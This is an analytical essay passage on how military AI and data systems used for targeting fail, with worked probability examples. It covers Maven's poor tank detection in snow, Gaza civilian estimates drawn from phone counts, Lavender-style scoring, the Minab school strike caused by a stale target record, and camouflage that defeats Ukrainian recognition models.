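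These differences add up along a route. A patrol that must cross three clearings that all appear empty has a 36 per cent chance of meeting no tank if the model detects 60 per cent of tanks, and a 20 per cent chance if it detects 30 per cent.

False reports need not change this result. If rocks and shadows trigger the model equally often whether or not a tank is nearby, they reduce the number of empty results by the same proportion in clearings with an undetected tank and in clearings without one. Empty results become rarer, but the chance that a clearing with an empty result contains a tank stays the same. At ten false reports per square kilometre, though, hardly any large area would look empty until someone had checked the reports and discarded the wrong ones.

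### Why flying over again may not help

Searching again would help make up for a 30 per cent detection rate if each pass had an independent 30 per cent chance of finding the tank. Three passes would then all miss a tank that was there with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 per cent. Three empty results would lower the chance that a tank was present from 50 per cent to 26 per cent.

But snow that hid a tank at nine o'clock is probably still there at ten, and the same model will receive nearly the same picture. Say that half of the tanks have snow on them and the model never finds those, while it finds the others 60 per cent of the time. The average detection rate is still 30 per cent, and after one pass nobody could tell the two situations apart. They separate as the passes add up:

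| Passes, all empty | Chance of a tank if misses are independent | Chance of a tank if the model can never find half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 33% | 37% |
| 3 | 26% | 35% |
| 5 | 14% | 34% |
| 10 | 3% | 33% |

In the right-hand column, more passes cannot lower the chance below one in three. An analyst who treats ten empty passes as ten separate pieces of evidence would call the clearing nearly safe and be wrong about one time in three.

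A second check is more useful if it would fail for different reasons than the first. Maven can use radar and infrared as well as ordinary photographs, and a white tank that is hard to see against snow in a photograph may still have a warm engine that infrared can detect. But the models for those sensors may have gaps too, and if they were also trained mostly on desert data, snow could cause several of them to fail at once. Because feeds can share weaknesses in this way, 179 data feeds do not amount to 179 independent searches.

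### The case for speed and coverage

Trained analysts also failed to identify about one tank in six, according to the Bloomberg figures. Members of the Maven team told Manson that it was hard to tell whether algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because the team had no human baseline. They also thought the comparison unfair, since an algorithm can search far more ground than any person and pass what it finds to a person to check.

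Two incidents support them. During a US raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. In another, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. Somebody thought both incidents worth retelling, so they show what the software can do at its best, but not how often it performs that well.

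The argument from coverage is stronger. A Maxar executive told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of images from the company's satellites. If analysts find 84 per cent of the tanks in the images they examine, but can examine only a tenth of the images, they find about 8 per cent of all the tanks. A model that examines every image and finds 30 per cent of the tanks finds nearly four times as many. At these rates, the model finds more tanks than the analysts if they can examine less than 36 per cent of the images. If the model finds 60 per cent of the tanks, that threshold rises to 71 per cent.

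That is a good reason to run the model over ground that nobody would otherwise look at, but it does not make the model's reports of empty ground any more reliable. A model can find most of the tanks that a headquarters hears about, and there can still be a 41 per cent chance that each clearing it reports as empty contains one.

The coverage argument also depends on people having time to check. At ten seconds each, the 1,000 false reports from 100 square kilometres would take one analyst nearly three hours to review. Probasco reports that in exercises, about 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war, but she gives no miss rate for either group. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson interviewed an Army targeter who started as a sceptic but ended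 up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as targets appeared. A reviewer who works like that will pass many of the false reports.

### A test that could settle it

A fair test would give the same images and the same deadline to analysts working alone, to the model alone and to analysts using the model. The testers would have to know where every vehicle was, so they would need an exercise with their own vehicles in recorded positions. Some vehicles would be under nets, some would be wrecks, and some areas would be empty. The 18th Airborne Corps already runs exercises in which units find practice targets and fire on them.

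The testers would then repeat the exercise in desert, forest and snow, before and after retraining. For each group, they would measure the share of all vehicles, including those in images nobody had time to open, that were found by the deadline, and the number of false reports per square kilometre. They would also record how often an area marked as empty held a vehicle, and fly some routes several times to see whether the same vehicles were missed each time.

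Testing on one snowy afternoon would not be enough to measure the recognition rate in snow reliably. With 100 tanks and independent misses, a measured rate of 30 per cent would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way. But if a single snowfall caused most of the misses, the 100 tanks would count as far fewer separate trials, and the testers would need to repeat the test on several days and in several places.

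Maven's defenders would be right about speed and coverage, even at a detection rate of 30 per cent, if analysts with the model found more vehicles in snow by the deadline than analysts without it. But the assisted analysts could find fewer, for instance if they stopped searching areas where the model had detected nothing, and then the defenders would be wrong.

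## Gaza: estimating where civilians are from mobile phones

In Gaza, the Israeli military used mobile phones to estimate how many civilians were still in an area it might attack. An estimate that is too low can get civilians killed, because a commander who believes most residents have left may approve a strike, or a heavier bomb, that they would have rejected had they known the true number.

### What the military has shown, and what others have reported

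In October 2023, days after ordering the roughly 1.1 million residents of northern Gaza to move south, the Israeli military showed the system to a New York Times journalist in a control room in Beersheba. Human Rights Watch's questions and answers on digital tools in Gaza (2024) draw on that journalist's report and on later ones in the Washington Post and the Guardian. The reports describe a live map that divided Gaza into 620 sections and coloured each according to how many residents had left. The system estimated each phone's location from the masts the phone could reach. Officers told journalists that this information helped determine what the military could do in a place and which weapons it would use.

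By midday on 16 October, phone data suggested that 700,000 people had left the north, according to ReadWrite's *Israel is tracking Gaza's cellphone data to inform military operations*. A neighbourhood was marked green once at least 75 per cent of its people had gone. Infostart's *Így célozza támadásait Izrael a Gázai övezetben* (2023), a Hungarian report, describes the air force's use of this system in Rimal, a wealthy district of Gaza City. Soldiers phoned some residents and asked them to leave, and later told pilots that Rimal was green because less than a quarter of the population remained. The Washington Post's *Israel touts civilian warning system, but for Gazans, nowhere is safe* (2023) defines green zones differently, as places where "up to" 75 per cent had fled. Under either definition, people could still be living in a green area. If 75 per cent of a district's 10,000 people leave,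 2,500 remain.

Most public information about how the military applied these figures to single buildings comes from press investigations, above all one by the New York Times in December 2024. It called the method "a crude statistical model", as ThePrint reports. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* explains the reported steps. The system compared phone and Wi-Fi use in a sector with prewar levels to estimate what share of the residents remained. Officers then assumed that a particular building had emptied at the same rate as the sector, typically without watching the building to check. If half the sector's residents had left, they would count a building that used to house ten people as holding five.

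The Forward reports that the military told the Times its methods "adhere to the rules of law". In an earlier statement to the Guardian about another tool, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said it assesses expected civilian harm separately for each target, using a variety of methods and intelligence sources. Lappin's *How the IDF is reducing civilian casualties in Gaza* cites a senior officer who said the map also drew on information from international aid organisations. The military did not answer the detailed questions Human Rights Watch sent it in May 2024.

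The formula may have corrected for phones that stopped working, but nobody outside the military has published it. Human Rights Watch could not establish when and where the military used its digital tools, so no one can trace a particular strike to a wrong phone count. The example below assumes there was no correction.

### The same phones, more people

Suppose a system assumes 0.8 reachable phones per resident. It detects 8,000 phones in a district and correctly reports 10,000 people. Then the power fails, and reachable phones per resident fall to 0.2. Nobody has left, but the system now detects only 2,000 phones. It divides 2,000 by 0.8 and reports 2,500 people, which wrongly implies that 75 per cent of residents have evacuated. Under the rule that ReadWrite describes, the district would turn green.

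If r₀ is the assumed number of reachable phones per resident and r is the real one, then

estimated people / real people = r / r₀

The value of 0.8 is only illustrative. Before the war, Gaza had 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions for about 2.3 million people, or about 0.45 per person. But the error in a system that compares current phone use with prewar use depends only on the relative fall, so a drop from 0.45 to about 0.11 produces the same error as a drop from 0.8 to 0.2.

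This is concept shift, because the relationship between the number of phones and the number of people has changed. A count of 2,000 phones used to indicate 2,500 people and now indicates 10,000. (It does not fit the strict definition, since the phone counts change too.) Several things can change this relationship in a war. Israel cut the power lines to Gaza, and Gaza's only power station shut down for lack of fuel, so people struggled to charge their phones. Strikes damaged the telephone network. When a mast fails, its phones may drop out of the count, or connect to a mast further away and appear in the wrong sector. Families who share one working phone look like one person.

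Movement can also distort the count, even without a power cut. Suppose 5,000 of the 10,000 residents leave, each with one phone. The 5,000 who stay have only 3,000 phones, perhaps because many of them are old, ill or very young. The system then estimates that 3,750 people remain, a quarter too few.

Large numbers of people left the north, and UN officials described the shelters in the south as far over capacity. The phone data correctly showed the direction of movement, but it may have been a much less reliable guide to how many people stayed. If the October estimate of 400,000 came only from the fall in northern phone use, and if those who stayed had half as many reachable phones per person as before the war, the real number was 800,000.

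The military also sent many of its warnings by phone. *Israel's map and evacuation messages for Gaza are adding to the chaos* (MPR News, 2023) reports the military's claim that it sent about 15 million text messages and 12 million recorded messages. Someone whose phone was dead could not receive them and was also missing from the estimate. Aircraft dropped leaflets too, but the people missing from the estimate were still among those least likely to have heard that they should leave.

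### Why the phone count cannot expose the error

The system measures only the number of reachable phones, which is the number of people multiplied by the reachable phones per person. A count of 2,000 could mean 2,500 people with 0.8 reachable phones each, 5,000 with 0.4, or 10,000 with 0.2. A drift monitor would detect a drop in the count, but the drop could mean either that people had evacuated or that fewer of their phones were reachable.

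Some failures would be obvious from their timing. The Washington Post's reporters saw the control room on a Monday in December, and that evening a near-total communications blackout hit Gaza. An operator would be unlikely to mistake that for an evacuation, because people can't leave their homes that fast. If batteries run down over several days while some residents are leaving, it is much harder to tell whether a phone has lost power or its owner has left.

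Because almost nobody could leave Gaza, an analyst could also check the estimates against the territory's total population. If two districts have 10,000 people each, and reachability falls to 0.2 in the first but stays at 0.8 in the second, the system will estimate 2,500 and 10,000 people, which is 7,500 too few. The analyst could scale both figures up until they add to 20,000, but this would give 4,000 people in the first district and 16,000 in the second, as if 6,000 people had moved from the first to the second.

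Following individual phones would help more. A phone that goes silent in the north and reappears in the south has moved, but if it doesn't reappear, its owner could be anywhere. An analyst who separated these cases would list the owners of the silent phones as unknown instead of evacuated. Even when a phone does move south, some of the family may not have gone with it.

### From a district to a single building

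Turning a sector estimate into an estimate for each building adds an error even if the phone count is perfect. Imagine a sector of 1,000 buildings with ten residents each. Half the people leave, and the other 5,000 gather in 250 buildings, 20 to a building. The model correctly estimates that half have gone and assigns five people to every building. The average is right, but 750 buildings are empty and each of the others holds four times the estimate. Just Security makes the same objection, that people in wartime cluster instead of spreading out evenly.

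The prewar number of residents may be wrong as well. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake, with population figures for each of the 620 blocks. These figures matched ten-year-old census data. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used them for. If the system did use them as its starting numbers, their error would multiply with the error from reduced phone use. For example, if 10,000 people live in a block but the file lists 8,000, and phone use is at a quarter of its old level, the system would estimate 2,000.

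### Checks that do not rely on phones

Several other sources could expose the error. The table's delay for drones is based on Just Security, which says the military could observe any building in Gaza within minutes. The other delays are rough estimates from the work each check involves.

| Check | Likely delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drone footage of a building | Minutes | Misses people who stay indoors |
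| Images of tents and crowded shelters | Hours to days | Misses people staying with relatives |
| Survey of residents | Days | Dangerous to carry out, and misses people whom interviewers cannot reach |
| Aid registrations | Days to weeks | Lists may include people twice or keep those who have moved on |
| Count of the dead after a strike | Days to months | Comes too late for the people in that strike |

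A slow check can still correct the ratio that the fast system relies on. Suppose interviewers question 100 randomly chosen people in the example district and find that 20 have a reachable phone. Allowing for sampling error, the real share is probably between 12 and 28 per cent. The 2,000 phones would then represent between about 7,000 and 17,000 people, a wide range that still rules out 2,500.

The control room's staff were already phoning residents, so they could have run a crude survey by asking each person how many people and how many working phones were in the home. Suppose the 2,000 phones belong to 1,000 households with five people and two phones each, and the other 5,000 residents have no working phone. The callers would find 2.5 people per phone and estimate 5,000 residents. That is twice what the system reported, but only half the true number, because the calls cannot reach homes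 without a working phone.

The military already had some of the other sources. The Washington Post saw three screens of high-resolution drone footage in the same room as the map, and Lappin's source mentioned the aid organisations. It is unclear from either report whether anyone used these sources to correct the phone estimates. Researchers outside the military have checked its evacuation orders without phone data, but slowly. Forensic Architecture (2024), a study dated March, compared the orders with testimony and with satellite images from October 2023 to February 2024.

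Counts of the dead could have served as ground-truth labels for checking the model. Just Security reports that the military rarely tried to count the civilians killed, even when it reviewed a strike, so officers could not tell how accurate the model was. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* describes a strike for which a later count exceeded the military's estimate, though it does not connect the estimate to phone data. Before striking the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023, the military calculated that about 100 people would be killed or wounded. A veteran involved in the mission told Haaretz that the death toll was around 250, a figure he and his colleagues based partly on numbers from Hamas.

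Just Security also says that the statistical approach is fast and may have been better than nothing in the first days of the war. In the Second World War, Allied statisticians used serial numbers from captured German tanks to estimate that Germany was building 246 a month. Spies had put the figure at 1,400, and German records later showed 245. But that method worked because the relation between serial numbers and production stayed the same. In Gaza, the war changed how many phones each person had, so the ratio of phones to people needed regular checking.

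### When a phone changes hands

Similar problems affect tools that reportedly score individuals. The best known is Lavender. +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024) describes it from interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said it rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, partly from patterns of communication. The IDF denies using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who is one. It says the "system" is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. Diario TI's *Qué se sabe de la tecnología que Israel usa para elegir objetivos* quotes Shlomi Ben-Meir, an editor at the media-monitoring group CAMERA, who objects that nobody can identify the sources or check their claims against particular orders or strikes.

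A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then head of the Israeli signals intelligence unit 8200, describes a similar "target machine" and lists frequent changes of phone among the features that could raise a person's score. Whether Lavender uses this feature is not public, but the feature illustrates how war can change what a signal means. Suppose 20 people in 1,000 are militants, and that in peacetime half of the militants and 2 per cent of everyone else change phones often. About one in three people who change phones often would then be a militant. In war, people lose, break and swap handsets. If this raises the shares to 90 per cent of militants and 60 per cent of everyone else, the figure falls to about one in 34.

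Phone data can also identify the wrong person. According to +972 Magazine's sources, Lavender sometimes flagged people using a device that had once belonged to a Hamas operative. One senior officer said most of its mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else. The sources also said the army approved wide use of the system about two weeks into the war, after manually checking several hundred targets and finding it 90 per cent accurate. That check could not cover phones that changed hands afterwards.

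In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside Israel's AI targeting system* (2026), an unnamed AI specialist says that a man Israel killed in Lebanon would have remained traceable even if he had switched SIM cards. But recognising the same handset under a new number does not show who is holding it. +972 Magazine's sources said that for junior targets, officers checked only that the person was a man, sometimes by listening to his voice. This check could detect that a phone had been passed to a wife, but not to a son or brother. The IDF says that its analysts must independently verify every target.

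## The Minab school strike: a target record years out of date

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American target records reportedly still listed the building as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building had stopped being part of the base about ten years before the attack, whereas in Gaza the relationship between phones and people changed within days.

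By July the US government had neither directly accepted blame nor published its findings, according to the Associated Press (2026). President Trump has said that old intelligence or an American mistake may have led to the strike, but he has also suggested that images of missile fragments could be AI fakes. The evidence that the United States fired the missiles is strong. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) reports that the military's own first damage assessments pointed to the United States within a week. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore) describes a video in which a missile hits the base while smoke rises from the direction of the school. Experts told the reporters that the missile looked like an American Tomahawk, a type that Iran does not have.

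### From naval compound to school

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the IRGC base inside one compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, according to Cohen and colleagues. The Washington Post (2026) dates the wall to 2015, while Associated Press' *Outdated intel likely led U.S. to carry out deadly strike* dates it to about 2017. The Associated Press also saw that a watchtower was gone and that the walls now had murals, mostly blue and pink and bright enough to see from space. Whichever date is right, the target record had been wrong for about nine years or more by the time of the strike.

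In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Reviewers looked at the building several times, but nobody updated the database. In December 2025 a satellite image showed dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing.

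The Pentagon's software for developing targets attached alerts to records overdue for checking. CNN's sources said senior commanders approved strikes despite these alerts, and two of them said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. "It was obviously old info," one source said (Aydogan, 2026).

The strike came on a Saturday morning, when the Iranian school week begins. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the building, and some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation.

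### The death toll

Iranian state media reported the highest death toll, 182 people (168 children and 14 teachers), while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. Straight Arrow News gives both figures. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Iranian authorities told the New York Times at least 175 people had died. Bloomberg puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

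Part of the difference may come from Iranian state media using the number 168 in two ways. Early reports gave it as the number of children killed. In November the state broadcaster Press TV gave it as the total number of dead, including 123 children aged 7 to 12, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). Sputnik is Russian state media and was repeating an Iranian claim, but the figure of 123 children matches Bloomberg's. Human Rights Watch matched some names on lists of the dead with names on body bags and caskets. This supports the accounts of many child deaths but does not settle the total.

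### An inquiry without a published report

The Pentagon announced an investigation in March and assigned it to a general from outside US Central Command (CENTCOM), which had carried out the strike. The general submitted findings to CENTCOM in April. Cohen's sources said that by early July the military had still not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant images and other intelligence. However, a US official told Cohen that the independent investigation replaced this stage, and that the delay since April was due to the need to examine failures that went back years.

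In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. In early December, there was still no news of its release. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* described a different report that month, about an Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. The House of Representatives' defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the school strike report to a committee within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon says that the investigation is still going on, so the 30 days would not yet have started. The Senate's draft also sought to force the report's release, and negotiators were still working on a joint text in October.

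In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by failing to take feasible precautions to verify the target. Its report is not binding. Iran says it has begun legal action in the United States and four European countries.

The evidence is stronger for some parts of this account than for others. Anyone can check the fence on commercial satellite images. Accounts of the 2019 note, the ignored alerts and the inquiry's findings all come from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists. A letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) to the defence secretary mentions the analyst's early doubts but cites public reporting for them, so it is not independent confirmation.

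### MIDB and MARS

The older of the two databases involved, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. A change like the one at Minab is recorded only if someone notices it, decides what it means, and corrects the entry.

The DIA oversees MIDB and is building its replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, or MARS. MARS uses AI and should automate much of this work, but it is years behind schedule. GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, according to The Decoder. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative target database. Outdated target data were also a problem before the Iran war. In Syria in the mid-2010s, American target data were sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

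Straight Arrow News reports that the old intelligence on Iran came from both MIDB and MARS. MARS is the newer database, but if an engineer copies a 2013 entry into it today, the entry still describes the site as it was in 2013.

### How quickly records go wrong

Suppose that every site has the same chance of changing its use in a given year, and call the yearly rate r. The chance that a site has kept its old use for t years is then e^(−rt), so the share of records that are wrong after t years is

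1 − e^(−rt)

If 2 per cent of sites change use each year, then rt, the rate multiplied by the time, is 0.2 after ten years, and about 18 per cent of records that old would be wrong. The share is 2 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after five and 33 per cent after twenty. In Singh and colleagues' simulated company, stale answers also depended on rt.

The 2 per cent is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At half a per cent a year, about 49 of the 1,000 records would be wrong, and at 5 per cent, about 393 would be. The military could measure the share of wrong records by rechecking a random sample. If 36 of 200 ten-year-old records turned out to be wrong, the true share would probably lie between about 13 and 23 per cent. The rule also assumes that sites never change back and that they change independently, though an army that closes one base may well close several.

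A wrong record does not always put civilians in danger, because an old barracks may now be a military warehouse, or nothing at all. If one in ten of the 180 changed sites on a list of 1,000 ten-year-old targets now had civilians in it, the list would contain 18 sites with civilians. According to CNN, much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old, but nobody has published the exact share. The figure of 18 is therefore not an estimate of how many strikes hit civilians by mistake.

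### Why mobile sites came first

Analysts could not update every record before the strikes began. Aydogan reports that they started with mobile and higher-threat sites, which left fixed sites such as the Minab compound largely unverified.

The ageing rule shows why that order looks sensible. If a missile launcher moves once every three days on average, 63 per cent of recorded positions are wrong after three days. If records of fixed sites go out of date at 2 per cent a year, they would take 50 years to reach the same share. An hour spent checking launchers therefore corrects far more records than an hour spent checking buildings, and launchers can also fire at American forces. Iran's navy was also a low priority for the DIA. The agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New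 York Times report carried by the Oman Observer.

But the number of wrong records is a poor measure of harm. A missile aimed at a launcher's old position will often hit empty ground, while one aimed at a barracks that has become a school hits the people inside. Checking records in order of how fast they go out of date would put launchers first and leave the more dangerous errors until last. A fairer order would also account for how many civilians might be present if the record were wrong, which could be hundreds for a building in a city.

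### Whether AI was to blame

Eighteen days after the strike, Semafor published the strongest case that people had caused it, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists. Military experts told him that the compound had probably been on a list the United States had compiled over decades. Human reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for a computer vision system to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Officials who spoke to the New York Times that month also thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and Klare quotes their phrase "human error in wartime".

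Bloomberg's September account of the Pentagon inquiry lists over-reliance on AI alongside faulty intelligence and old imagery. Some CENTCOM staff had expected Palantir's Maven Smart System to flag dated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Officials also blamed cuts to the staff who work to protect civilians and the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to check targets.

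These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Albergotti's sources say that people failed to notice or record a change, and Bloomberg's say that people also trusted software to notice it for them. Neither account says that a model misidentified an image of the school as a naval base. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* likewise finds no evidence in the available reporting that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school. A former CIA director, unnamed in the Bengali-language newspaper Ajker Patrika, said he believed that a person had made the decision and that AI had helped choose the target.

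Sources still disagree about whether AI or people put the school on the target list. Klare, describing CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, writes that the school was on an AI-generated list that lacked adequate human supervision. Albergotti's experts thought it more likely that people had listed the compound long before. Both could be right if Maven ranked records that people had entered years earlier, but no published account shows whether the school was in such a ranking, or how high.

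Bloomberg's account of reliance deserves more weight than Semafor's because it appeared six months later and draws on people involved in the inquiry, whose investigators had interviewed service members. But it is still a second-hand description of a report that outsiders can't read. Albergotti's own argument is that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in more information. That holds only if the software is connected to recent images or the internet, because software that reads only the target file will repeat any errors in it.

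CNN's sources describe alerts that commanders saw and set aside, while Bloomberg's describe staff who were waiting for software to warn them. The alerts may have been too common to be useful, which could explain the difference. If most records on a list were overdue for review, most would have carried an alert, and the one on the school would have looked like all the others. A commander could have learned from it that the record was old, but not that it was wrong.

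The effect of the staff cuts is also hard to judge. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon dismantled its programme for reducing civilian harm before the war. Straight Arrow News, citing that investigation, says that around 90 per cent of the mission disappeared and that CENTCOM's team fell from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a handful of posts. CENTCOM's spokesman denied that only one person was doing this work. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that staff there had discussed updating the no-strike lists, which name protected places such as schools and hospitals, and that this work stopped after the cuts. An up-to-date list could have protected the school even if MIDB had stayed the same. But Bryant also said that the lists were already known to be out of date when he worked there, so the cuts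 ended a possible fix for a problem that already existed.

### A stale record, with one complication

On the reported facts, the main fault at Minab was an outdated target record. The record was correct when the building belonged to the naval base but wrong once it became a school, so it counts as a freshness error under the test that Singh and colleagues use.

The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old, according to The Decoder. That would date it to about 2019, when the wall and the separate entrance were already there. If a later reviewer opened that image and still approved the target entry, they missed evidence of the change, which is an ordinary mistake of interpretation. The published accounts do not say what the reviewers looked at, so the error may have come partly from an outdated record and partly from misreading the imagery.

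Neither kind is distribution shift. Even if Maven's recognition models had been perfectly accurate that morning and the language models had summarised the file without error, the school would still have been on the list. Retraining would not have helped, and neither would a drift monitor, because it cannot distinguish a wrong entry in the usual format from a correct one.

Software can still make a stale record more dangerous by moving it along faster. If a proper check of one target takes an hour, checking 1,000 targets takes 125 eight-hour shifts. People who draw up a list slowly can do some of that checking as they go, but when software assembles and ranks the list in minutes, checking becomes the slowest step, and commanders in a hurry have a reason to skip it. The military also has an optional procedure, target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether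 CENTCOM used it before this strike. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign.

### What could have caught the error

The simplest fix is an expiry date that blocks a target record from use until someone has checked it again. The alerts on the Iranian records were warnings that commanders could dismiss. A block would have kept the school off the target list until a reviewer had checked its record, but it would have saved the school only if the reviewer had used a recent image and interpreted it correctly.

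An expiry date produces many needless reviews. At the 2 per cent rate, blocking 1,000 ten-year-old records would hold up about 820 correct ones to catch 180 wrong ones. A two-year limit would hold up about 25 correct records for every wrong one, because fewer records go wrong in two years. But under the shorter limit, about 2 per cent of all records would be wrong at any moment, compared with 9 per cent under a ten-year limit, if reviews were spread evenly over the years and caught every change.

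Commanders could reasonably object to such a block because some of the 820 correct records might be for air-defence sites, and pilots could die if those sites are left alone on the first day. They would want a way to override it. If overriding takes one click, the block is no better than the old alert. It would be safer to require a named officer to attach a recent image and say what it shows, which takes minutes and leaves evidence of who checked.

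Linking the databases would have addressed a different delay. The fence was up by about 2016, but nobody recorded the change until the analyst wrote the note in 2019. Target planners could not see the note during the nearly seven years before the missiles struck in 2026, and a link would have removed most of that delay. It should produce few false alerts, since analysts write notes about a small share of sites, but it can catch only changes that somebody has already noticed. The note should prompt a review rather than overwrite the entry automatically, because one analyst's mistake could otherwise remove a real base from the database.

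Automated image comparison can detect changes that nobody has noticed. The fence, the new entrance, the missing watchtower and the painted walls were all visible from above. But the result depends heavily on which older image is used. Comparing an image from 2019 with one from 2026 could have revealed little, because the fence and the entrance were in both. The older image would have had to match the original description, as one from 2013 did.

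Such software will also flag new roofs, parked lorries and different shadows. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of the sites that have changed use and 30 per cent of those that have not. Among the 1,000 old records, it would flag 162 wrong ones and 246 correct ones, so about 40 per cent of its alerts would be useful. If the military ran it every year on records that had been correct a year earlier, only 20 sites in 1,000 would have changed use, and 94 per cent of its alerts would be false. It would also miss changes that can't be seen from outside, such as a clinic that opens inside an old barracks. And because the software is itself a learned model, snow or images from a new satellite could make it less accurate.

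Checking public maps would have been the easiest way to catch this error. Online maps labelled the school clearly, its website had information about pupils and teachers, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, as Albergotti notes. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing target records with services such as Google Maps and sending conflicts to a person, according to The Decoder. The ease of such a search also matters legally, because the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, as Human Rights Watch points out.

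Map labels can mislead too. A working base may contain a mosque or a clinic for its own soldiers, and a label may be old or in the wrong place. An opponent who knew that a label removed a site from the target list could label every barracks a kindergarten. A label is therefore a good reason to check a target again, but not enough on its own to delete it. A missing label also proves little, especially in places that few people map.

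The table compares the four checks on the same 1,000 ten-year-old records. For illustration, it assumes that analysts have left notes on 20 per cent of the changed sites and 2 per cent of the unchanged ones, and that public maps show something civilian at 30 per cent of the changed sites and 10 per cent of the unchanged ones.

| Check | Wrong records flagged, out of 180 | Correct records flagged, out of 820 | Would it have flagged Minab? |
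|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year expiry date | 180 | 820 | Yes, if the clock ran from the last real update |
| Linked analysts' notes | 36 | 16 | Yes, from 2019 |
| Image comparison | 162 | 246 | Probably, if the older image predated the fence |
| Public maps | 54 | 82 | Yes |

Since the strike, Palantir has built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, a source told Bloomberg. Such tools could be most useful for deciding which records people should check first. Suppose analysts have time to check only 300 of the 1,000 records before a war begins. If they choose at random, they will find about 54 of the 180 wrong ones. Suppose they instead start with sites that the image comparison flagged and that also have a note or a civilian map label. If the signals are independent, there will be about 100 such sites, and 71 of their records will be wrong. Using the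 other 200 checks on sites that only the image comparison flagged would find about 59 more, for a total of 130. The Minab school had the analyst's note, the map label and the visible fence, so its record would have been in the first 100.

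## Ukraine: keeping recognition models current against an adapting enemy

The target record behind the Minab strike stayed wrong for years because nobody corrected it. Ukraine's armed forces add new drone video to their training data every day, but their recognition models can still fall behind because Russian forces change their equipment and habits in response.

Russian military lorries in occupied territory have appeared painted in bold stripes since Ukraine stepped up drone strikes on supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, according to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told the broadcaster that the painted lorries no longer look like the images the models learned from. A person can still recognise them, but a model would need retraining on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles, and the Russians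 could then change the pattern again. They may already have done so, since recent photographs show a lorry with swirls instead of stripes. This is Humphreys's expert opinion, and nobody has published a detection rate for painted lorries. But Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that simple coverings on parked aircraft gave many computer vision models trouble.

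### Which kind of shift each change causes

Most of the visible changes are covariate shift, because the image changes but the correct label doesn't. Snow, fog and craters change the background, while nets, paint and improvised armour change how a vehicle looks. A "turtle tank", which carries a home-made armoured shell, is still a tank, and Resilience Media notes that developers can now train their systems on real examples. Jamming and weak signals can blur or freeze the video without changing what is in front of the camera.

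Covariate shift doesn't always make recognition harder. In *Mrznou vojáci i elektronika*, an AFP report carried by Lidovky.cz, soldiers said that ice covers their cameras and fog and low cloud make flying difficult. But they also said that tracks stand out in snow and thermal cameras show body heat much more clearly in winter. Project Maven's models did badly in snow in Ukraine, but a thermal model looking for infantry might do better in January than in July.

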